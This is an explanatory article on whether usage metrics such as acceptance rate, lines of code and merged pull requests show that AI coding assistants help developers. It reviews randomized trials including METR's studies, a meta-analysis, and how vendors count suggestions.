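# Do usage metrics show whether AI coding assistants help developers?

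## What coding assistants record and what counts as help

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to write or change software code. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts code for software projects, launched the first widely used one, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. Employers who pay for these tools want to know whether their developers benefit, and the easiest evidence to collect is usage metrics. These are numbers that software records automatically about how people use a tool, such as how many suggestions they accept, on how many days they open it, and how many tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes for them. Studies that gave the tool to randomly chosen developers have sometimes produced results that conflict with these metrics.

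### Three generations of tool

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide the assistants into three generations. Autocomplete, the form in which Copilot began, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types, and the developer accepts it or types something else. Since early 2025 developers have also had coding agents, which carry out a task from a description. An agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

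Demirer and his co-authors use the term "sync" for agents that work beside the developer, who watches and approves changes. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the code editor Cursor. "Async" agents work alone after the developer hands over a task, often by assigning the agent an item from the project's list of things to fix. The developer comes back later to a finished set of changes. GitHub introduced an async agent in May 2025. In practice, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

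### From a line of code to a release

Code reaches users by a fairly standard route. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves each group of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. Developers usually work on separate branches of the code so that they do not disturb one another. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the changes for review. Colleagues read the code, may ask for corrections, and then merge it into the main code. From time to time the team publishes the main code for users as a numbered version, called a release.

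Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines, the first step toward a release. An agent working beside the developer writes lines and edits whole files, and it can make commits and pull requests easier to prepare, for example by summarizing the changes. An agent working alone also produces the commits and the pull request. In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues use, none of the three takes part in the release.

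### What vendors and employers can record

Each step leaves traces that a vendor or an employer can count.

| Step | What happens | What a vendor or employer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and files | A developer or an assistant writes code | Suggestions shown and accepted, lines added and deleted, prompts, tokens, active users |
| Commit | A developer or an agent saves a described change | Commits, and the share of their lines that match the assistant's output |
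| Pull request | A developer or an agent submits changes | Pull requests opened, including those opened by agents |
| Review and merge | Colleagues check the changes and accept them | Review comments applied, pull requests merged, time from opening to merge |
| Release | The team publishes a version | How often the team releases, and how long a commit takes to reach users |

Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown to developers that they accept. GitHub counts clicking the Copy button beside a block of code as an acceptance, but not selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C. Anthropic reports the lines of code that users accept from Claude Code but does not track what they delete afterwards, so if a developer accepts 50 lines and deletes 45 of them an hour later, the count is still 50.

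This scheme fits agents badly. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* page explains that Copilot's agent edits files without waiting for the user to accept each suggestion. In the page's sample log, an agent adds 2,342 lines and deletes 947, with zero acceptances. Claude Code has an accept rate because its users can approve or reject proposed edits, and Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* supplies both counts for each user. Acceptance figures from two products can therefore describe quite different behaviour.

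Once code is committed or merged, the vendor has to work out which of it came from the assistant. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics* page, the editor keeps a signature of every line its AI suggests and looks for matches in the same author's later commits. A program that automatically reformats code can prevent a match. Anthropic compares each merged pull request with Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it, and leaves out code that the developer has substantially rewritten. If even one line matches, the whole pull request counts as "with" Claude Code.

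The three vendors' dashboards don't track code after it is merged, but employers can do so in their own systems. Two established measures are deployment frequency (how often an organization releases) and lead time (how long a commit takes to get into use). Both come from the DORA research programme, as Forsgren, Storey and colleagues explained in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021).

Anthropic describes its pull request figures as deliberately conservative and says they underestimate Claude Code's actual impact. The figures may well undercount the lines Claude Code wrote, but that doesn't mean they underestimate its impact, because the developer might have written the same lines anyway.

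### Help as a comparison

An assistant helps a developer if they achieve more with it than they would have without it, on the same work and in the same period. Researchers call the outcome without the assistant the counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as a statistical description of what would have happened to specific individuals in an alternative scenario.

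Nobody can observe one person's outcomes under both of the options being compared. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook section titled *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. Her doctors cannot find out how long she would have lived if she had had surgery instead.

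The same gap appears in a usage log. Take two invented developers, Ines and Tom, who both use an autocomplete tool throughout March.

| | Ines | Tom | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Days active | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Pull requests merged with the tool | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Pull requests the developer would have merged without it | 7 | 12 | No |
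| Help | +3 | −2 | No |

Ines is new to the programming language, and the suggestions save her a lot of searching through documentation. Tom knows his code well and loses time reading and repairing suggestions that look right but are wrong. The tool helps Ines and holds Tom back, yet their logs are identical. Even if the logs included token counts or minute-by-minute timings, they would not show how March would have gone for either of them without the tool.

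### Four meanings of help

The example counts merged pull requests, but help can be defined in other ways. It can mean that a given task takes less time, or that a developer finishes more work in a month. Faster tasks do not always lead to more finished work, because the developer may spend the saved hour checking the result or doing a task that nobody would otherwise have done. An assistant may also affect the quality of the code, including how many bugs it contains and how easily the next person can change it. An employer may care most about value, such as revenue, lower costs and satisfied customers.

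An assistant can help in one of these senses but not in another. Forsgren and colleagues point out that a developer who produces a lot of code may not be producing good code, that good code may not give customers anything they want, and that features customers love may not help the business.

The same developers can rate a tool differently depending on whether they are asked about satisfaction or time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Some 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 reported saving two hours or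 more but were neutral or dissatisfied.

Both questions asked developers for their own estimates, so the survey cannot establish how much time Copilot saved. It does suggest that satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved. In follow-up interviews with 11 employees, the researchers also heard about effects that neither question covers, such as whether developers keep building technical expertise and whether they still feel the work is theirs.

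### SPACE and the case against a single number

The standard argument against measuring productivity with one number comes from the 2021 article by Forsgren and colleagues, which predates Copilot's launch. Their framework, SPACE, takes its name from the initials of five dimensions:

- satisfaction and well-being
- performance, meaning outcomes such as reliability and customer satisfaction
- activity, meaning counts of actions or outputs
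- communication and collaboration
- efficiency and flow, meaning progress with few interruptions or delays

The article argues, in part, that the same activity count can have opposite causes. A team may make more commits because it has better tools, or because its members are working long hours to get around bad ones. When offices closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, some activity measures rose while some developers were close to burnout. Measurement also changes behaviour. A team that managers judge only on its own completed tasks has little reason to help anyone else. The article therefore recommends using measures from at least three dimensions and getting at least one of those measures by asking people. Most of what coding assistants log falls under the activity dimension.

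Research on coding assistants has not settled on a common set of measures either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found 187 markers of productivity or something related to it. In each of the review's two stages, the typical study used five. Only five of the 27 studies that explicitly set out to examine productivity used the SPACE framework. The choice of marker seems to affect the findings, since 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with about 55% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, partly because some studies contributed several results.

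SPACE widens the list of outcomes worth measuring, but it does not supply the missing row in Tom's table. Even five measures of his March with the tool would not show how March would have gone without it.

### Estimating the missing half

The simplest way to estimate what developers would have done without an assistant is to compare them with other developers. GitHub offers customers an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged Copilot users by the average for users it classes as passive. In GitHub's example, 20 a month against 10 gives a multiplier of 2. GitHub presents the figure as a guide to the potential lift from becoming a more engaged user, but the two averages come from different people. If the engaged users already merged 20 a month before they had Copilot, the multiplier would still be 2 even though Copilot had added nothing.

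GitHub's grouping rule compounds the problem because it can count a user as engaged after Copilot has automatically reviewed their pull requests on two days out of 28, even if they never asked it for anything. When reviews are automatic, opening pull requests helps put a developer in the engaged group, and the multiplier then shows that group merging more of them.

Analytics tools can also use assumptions to estimate help that they don't record directly. Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* page describes a tab with an "estimated productivity lift" and an estimated annual value. Customers can adjust the inputs to the formulas to match their own assumptions. This makes the calculation easy to inspect, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on those inputs.

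Difference-in-differences is a more careful way to compare users with non-users. It compares how much each group changes, so existing differences between them cancel out. Suppose that engaged users went from 17 pull requests a month to 20 after adopting a tool, while a comparison group without it went from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is (20 − 17) − (10 − 8) = 1 pull request a month, far less than the doubling that comparing 20 with 10 would suggest. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is called parallel trends. This assumption fails if, for example, developers tend to adopt the tool just as they start a big project.

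Demirer and colleagues face this problem in their data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They match each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also check that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and they repeat the analysis on coding tools that do not use AI, where it should find no effect. These checks make the assumption more believable, though similar trends before adoption don't guarantee that they would have continued afterwards.

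In a randomized trial, chance rather than choice decides which people or tasks get the tool. Because the assignment doesn't depend on skill, enthusiasm or the size of the next project, the groups are alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. The results of the group without the tool can therefore be used to estimate how the other group would have done without it. The difference between the groups is an estimate of the tool's average effect, which may not match its effect on any individual. A trial with equal numbers of developers like Ines and Tom would show a gain of about half a pull request a month, although the tool does not have that effect on any of them.

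Chance can still put more of the fast developers in one group, especially in a small trial. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around their estimate. Suppose a trial finds that tasks take 10% less time with a tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% less to 5% more. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. This interval includes both zero and a 20% saving, so the trial has ruled out neither, and it would be a mistake to report that the tool does not work. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many participants or tasks. Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for whether the developers in the trial resemble developers elsewhere or whether the tool has changed since.

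## Randomized trials of coding assistants

Randomized trials are the best available check on usage metrics, but their results vary widely. In a 2022 trial, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task in less than half the time taken by those without it. In an early 2025 trial, experienced developers took about a fifth longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The trials differed in their tools, tasks, developers and measures of success, so neither result applies to coding assistants in general.

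The percentages also need care because researchers use "faster" in more than one sense. If a task takes 50% less time, the developer works at twice the speed, and researchers may call that 50% faster or a 2x speedup. Changes in task time are easier to compare. With a change of −20%, a one-hour task takes 48 minutes, and with +20% it takes 72 minutes.

### Autocomplete on set tasks and at work

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported one of the first trials of Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. They asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Developers with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). According to *Dear Diary* (2024), which describes a later workplace trial of AI coding tools, 95 professional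 programmers took part in the Copilot trial in spring 2022, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many finished.

Autocomplete could evidently speed up some programming even then, but the task suited the tool unusually well. The server was very basic, and developers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The model's training data probably also included many similar programs. Three of the trial's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

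Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested a harder task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* They gave 96 Google engineers the same complex assignment, of a kind common in large companies, and let a random group use Google's internal AI features. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the engineers with AI were about 21% faster. Engineers who normally coded more hours a day seemed to gain more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval around the 21% estimate was wide, and the researchers warned against assuming that it would hold for other tools or later dates.

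Set tasks are easier to time, but trials on ordinary work are more relevant to employers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments that randomized which of 4,867 developers at three companies got an AI assistant first. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, as measured by pull requests. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Gains were larger among less experienced developers.

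This agrees well with Google's result if tasks stay the same size, because someone who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each. Becker and colleagues object that an assistant can lead developers to divide their work into smaller pull requests. A developer who submits a feature as two pull requests instead of one doubles the count without doing any more work.

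### Experienced developers on their own code

METR's first trial used real work and defined each task before anyone knew whether the developer could use AI on it. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The recruits had, on average, worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour.

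The trial ran from February to June 2025. For each task, the developer described a piece of work that the project needed, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and split it up if it would take more than about two hours. The developer then forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. Next, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help; otherwise they could use a search engine but not generative AI. Developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. After submitting a pull request and making any changes the reviewer asked for, they reported how long they had spent before and after the review.

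One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences was treating each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

Because the description came before the coin flip, developers could not improve their results by splitting the work into more pull requests or writing longer code. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

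On tasks where they could use AI, the developers mostly chose the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's chat or agent on most of those tasks, so the trial tested early coding agents working with a developer as well as autocomplete.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of average times, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. By chance, however, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

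log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + error

"AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and "forecast" is the time they expected to need without it. In effect, the equation compares tasks that developers expected to be equally long. Because it uses logarithms, b converts to a percentage change of e^b − 1. A b of about 0.17 corresponds to the trial's main result, that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%).

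That interval only just excludes zero, and it comes from 16 people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the range of results if other researchers repeated the trial. If the true effect varied between trials as much as it does in medicine and economics, the results could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. This reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about other developers.

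### Where the time went

The developers slowed down even though using AI was optional, and anyone who noticed it was wasting their time could have stopped. They may have kept using it on tasks where it didn't help because they expected it to speed them up and still believed afterwards that it had.

To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity. They analysed 84 of those hours, from 74 tasks, after dropping recordings with technical faults, rule-breaking or times that didn't match the developers' reports. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9%.

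Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then threw the changes away and solved it by hand.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overconfidence in AI, the AI's unreliable output, the size and complexity of the projects, the developers' familiarity with the code, and unwritten knowledge about the projects. For instance, one developer explained that a particular line had to stay for an unusual case of backward compatibility, which the model had no information about.

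Comparisons within the trial give some support to the familiarity explanation. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well and on those they could do without looking anything up. Developers' comments fit this pattern. One who was working for the first time with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically on events such as commits, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

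Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain it either, since developers who used comparable editors with and without AI took 24% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Cheating doesn't account for the result, because the researchers found only three instances in 54 recordings.

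Several explanations for the slowdown remain open. Developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI, or accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. Several said that taking part in the experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI. They might also have done better with much more practice than the trial allowed. Becker and colleagues caution against relying on any one subgroup comparison, because the trial was already small.

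### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use.

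The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. The estimate for returning developers is very different from the first trial's, which was 19% more time with AI, but the earlier figure covers all 16 original developers and the later one covers only the ten who returned.

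METR thinks even the later estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some would not take part, so the trial lacked some of the people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

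Developers who did take part could keep tasks out of the trial. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would then save 20% of the total time. If the developer submits only those six tasks to a randomized trial, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving. Randomization gives an unbiased estimate only for the tasks that enter the trial.

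The argument for a lower bound depends on developers having some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. They may not, since participants in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect. If developers' expectations were unrelated to the real savings, the withheld tasks would resemble the submitted ones, and leaving them out would not bias the estimate.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the analyst TFD (2026), reanalyzes METR's published data. AI reduced task times by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developers' expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's argument. But the gap is modest, and TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation.

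TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks or developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest estimated gains. This gave an estimated speedup of about 20%. As TFD says, no calculation can truly correct for missing observations, and the assumptions in this one were chosen to favor large gains.

Coding agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took in the trial, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Counting the waiting time would have made AI look slower than it was, while leaving out some of the time spent checking the agent's work would have made it look faster. Parallel work therefore makes the estimated speedup less reliable, but not necessarily too low.

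Unfinished tasks could also bias the result. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers tended to abandon the longest tasks, the average time for completed no-AI tasks would be too low, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, so the times may not be for equivalent work.

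METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* more strongly says that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The trial better supports the more cautious description, because the raw estimates moved toward a larger speedup, but most of the evidence that the speedup is large comes from what developers said about the work they had kept out of the trial.

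### Comparing one model with another

Raising the pay or running shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. Researchers could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects that more developers would then refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise because developers vary so much in skill.

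*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on how to measure the effect of AI on people's work, proposes comparing people using the current generation of AI with people using the next one, rather than with a no-AI group. Nobody would have to give up AI, and researchers could keep setting new tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Every participant had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training on new data. Participants had eight hours of active human time, which counts the person's own work.

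Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight hours. That is a speedup of 1.8x (8 / 4.4), or 45% less human time for the same result.

This design prevents participants from picking tasks that suit AI. But it doesn't include a comparison with unaided work, so the pilot can't show how much Fable 5 speeds people up relative to using no AI. They would be about 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed on this task, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

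The task also probably suits AI, because a person or a model can run the script, see how long it takes and try again. Much ordinary development lacks such quick, clear feedback. METR presents the work as a test of the method in a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) includes a productivity analysis of 14 studies that came out between 2022 and 2025, ten of them randomized trials. Nine of the 14 studies measured how long tasks took, four counted commits and one counted lines of code.

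The researchers compared these different outcomes using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of results within them, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled estimate was 0.33 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.33 means the average developer with AI does better than about 63% of developers without it.

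The variance that Maier and colleagues report implies that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.47 across studies, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings like those in the analysis, so a company can't simply apply the average effect to its own developers.

The average effect varied widely by research setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source averages were not significantly different from zero, and they are uncertain because the analysis included only three company studies and four open-source studies. Still, the differences are a good reason not to expect gains on a short assigned task to carry over to everyday work.

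Studies with a lower risk of bias also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.50 for studies with a higher risk. The difference was not statistically significant, but the higher-risk studies may have raised the pooled estimate.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found no rise in the pooled effect as AI improved. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. The evidence for this seems weak, because each new study is averaged with all the earlier ones, so the pooled effect changes slowly, and six of the 14 studies tested Copilot. The analysis also had a cut-off at the end of 2025, so it could not include METR's results for returning developers or anything on the models of 2026.

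### Why the results differ

| Trial | Tool | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | One basic set task | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | AI assistant with a model weaker than GPT-4 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests (about 6% to 46% more) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | One complex set task | About 21% less time |
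| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor, February to June 2025 | Developers' own projects | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, returning developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Developers' own projects | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Developers' own projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR, pilot | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6, 2026 | One set research task | 45% less time than with the older model |

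The first trial in the table and METR's early-2025 trial differ in almost every respect. Participants in the first trial worked on a small, self-contained program and had no existing code to understand. METR's participants were experts who had a newer tool and worked on large projects they had known for years. We can't infer from the size of the gap between the results which difference mattered most, so comparisons within a single trial, or between trials of the same people, are more useful.

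Such comparisons fairly consistently suggest that AI helps less when developers have more experience. Less experienced developers gained more in the company trials, and METR's experts lost more time on familiar work. General experience and familiarity with the work are different, however, so a veteran programmer could benefit from AI in a language they are new to while losing time with it on their own project. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between studies of students, experienced programmers and mixed groups, but had too few studies to rule one out.

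The second trial does not support the idea that AI helps more on smaller projects. Becker and colleagues suggested that AI struggled in their first trial partly because the projects were large and old. The new recruits to the second trial had some smaller and newer projects, but their estimated gain was 4%, against 18% for the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, and the two groups may also have withheld different kinds of task.

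The most direct evidence that newer tools help more comes from the ten developers who took part in both METR trials. They worked under much the same rules each time, and their later result was far more favourable to AI. They had also had more time to learn to use AI, so better models are not the only possible reason. The pilot separates the effect of better models from that of experience more cleanly, because participants used different models during the same study. The newer model was clearly better on the pilot's task.

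The choice of outcome measure can reverse a trial's conclusion. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which is roughly a quarter more per hour worked. The assistant would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only lines of code. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because developers sometimes went beyond the original task, and some may just have been a longer way of doing the same thing.

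## Acceptance rate

Few companies can run a randomized trial every time they buy a coding tool or a vendor changes the model behind it. For autocomplete, many have relied on acceptance rate instead. According to LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article for engineering managers, it had become the de facto measure of whether coding assistants work. The formula is short:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

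Both counts depend on choices by whoever builds the tool or analyses the log, and those choices can double the result.

### What counts as shown and accepted

Autocomplete tools don't make a suggestion every time the developer pauses. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) gives average counts for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022.

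| Event | Average per developer | Share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Accepted, and at most lightly edited ten minutes later | 382 | 20% |
| Accepted, and unchanged ten minutes later | 241 | 13% |

The acceptance rate was 27%, but it would be 13% if it counted only accepted code that developers left unchanged. GitHub also chose how many suggestions to show. If Copilot had not shown weak suggestions, the acceptance rate would have risen without any change to the model.

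Acceptance is also hard to define. In most logs it means pressing the Tab key, whatever the developer does next. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 55 programming students, did not count a suggestion as accepted if the student immediately edited or deleted it, but did if the student typed it out by hand. By that rule, the students accepted about 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with about 48% if every press of Tab counted.

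The usual formula also counts a one-line suggestion the same as a long one. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* that developers at the business-data company accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines.

### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

Much of the metric's authority comes from the study by Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub. They wanted to know which usage metric best matched what developers said about their own productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's free preview for everyday programming. They reported 2,631 responses and could match 2,047 of them to usage data.

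Respondents rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and others covered frustration, speed on repetitive tasks and staying in the flow. The researchers averaged the 12 answers to measure perceived productivity, then calculated how strongly each usage metric correlated with that average.

| Usage metric | Correlation with perceived productivity |
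|---|---|
| Accepted ÷ shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged ÷ shown | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Accepted and unchanged ÷ shown | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged ÷ accepted | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Unchanged ÷ accepted | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Number of suggestions shown | 0.01 |

The ranges cover checks at 30 seconds and at two, five and ten minutes after the developer accepted the suggestion. "Mostly unchanged" means the developer had altered less than a third of the suggestion.

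Acceptance rate ranked highest, which surprised the researchers. They had expected persistence, the survival of accepted code, to matter more, because a developer who accepts a bad suggestion has to read it and then delete it. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the developer rewrites it.

Acceptance rate clearly outperformed persistence only when persistence meant the share of accepted suggestions that developers keep. That share, taken alone, had almost no relation to how productive developers felt. Multiplying it by the acceptance rate gives the share of all shown suggestions that developers accept and keep, and this measure did almost as well as acceptance rate.

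Even the strongest correlation, 0.24, was weak. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences in acceptance rate account for roughly 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The study also doesn't establish why the two are related. People who like Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and also rate it more highly, whether or not it saves them time.

The study measured productivity only as developers perceived it. Ziegler and colleagues say that perceived productivity isn't necessarily actual productivity, and that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions will probably not get more done. GitHub's blog post about the study, *Research*, is less careful and presents the finding under a heading that links Copilot with "improved developer productivity".

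*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, compared acceptance with measured speed. In it, 243 people, mostly students, solved short programming tasks for 35 minutes, either without AI or with one of several models, offered through autocomplete or a chat window. Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less and those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, while those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more.

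Acceptance rates did not follow that order. Autocomplete users accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions, 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. A manager choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the one whose users were slower. Participants rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful of the three, so acceptance rates again matched their opinions.

In this experiment, persistence was a better guide to time saved than acceptance rate. The researchers checked accepted suggestions for up to a minute, and those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. But the evidence against acceptance rate is only suggestive. The difference in acceptance rate between the CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12). The times also combine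 autocomplete and chat users.

### Zoominfo's deployment

Zoominfo is one company that came to rely on acceptance rate. After a two-week trial with 126 engineers in August 2023, it offered Copilot to all of its roughly 400 developers. Bakal and colleagues, who worked there, thought productivity would be hard to measure after only a short period of use. They chose acceptance rate because GitHub recommended it and Ziegler and colleagues had found it the best predictor of perceived productivity.

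The 33% and 20% figures come from 26 days in November and December 2024. On an average day, Copilot showed Zoominfo's developers about 6,500 suggestions containing 15,000 lines. Accepted suggestions averaged fewer than one and a half lines, compared with more than two for all suggestions. Developers may have preferred short suggestions or taken only part of longer ones, since Zoominfo counted partial acceptances as full ones.

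In a separate survey, 90% of respondents said Copilot cut the time their tasks took, with a median reduction of 20%. The paper concludes that Copilot contributed significantly to productivity, but the study had no comparison group, and the company had not yet worked out whether Copilot had affected its release measures.

A 20% time saving is hard to reconcile with the acceptance data. On average, each developer received about 20 suggestions per weekday and accepted six or seven. If a developer's coding would take four hours a day without Copilot, a 20% saving would be 48 minutes, so each accepted suggestion, typically a line or two, would have to save more than seven minutes.

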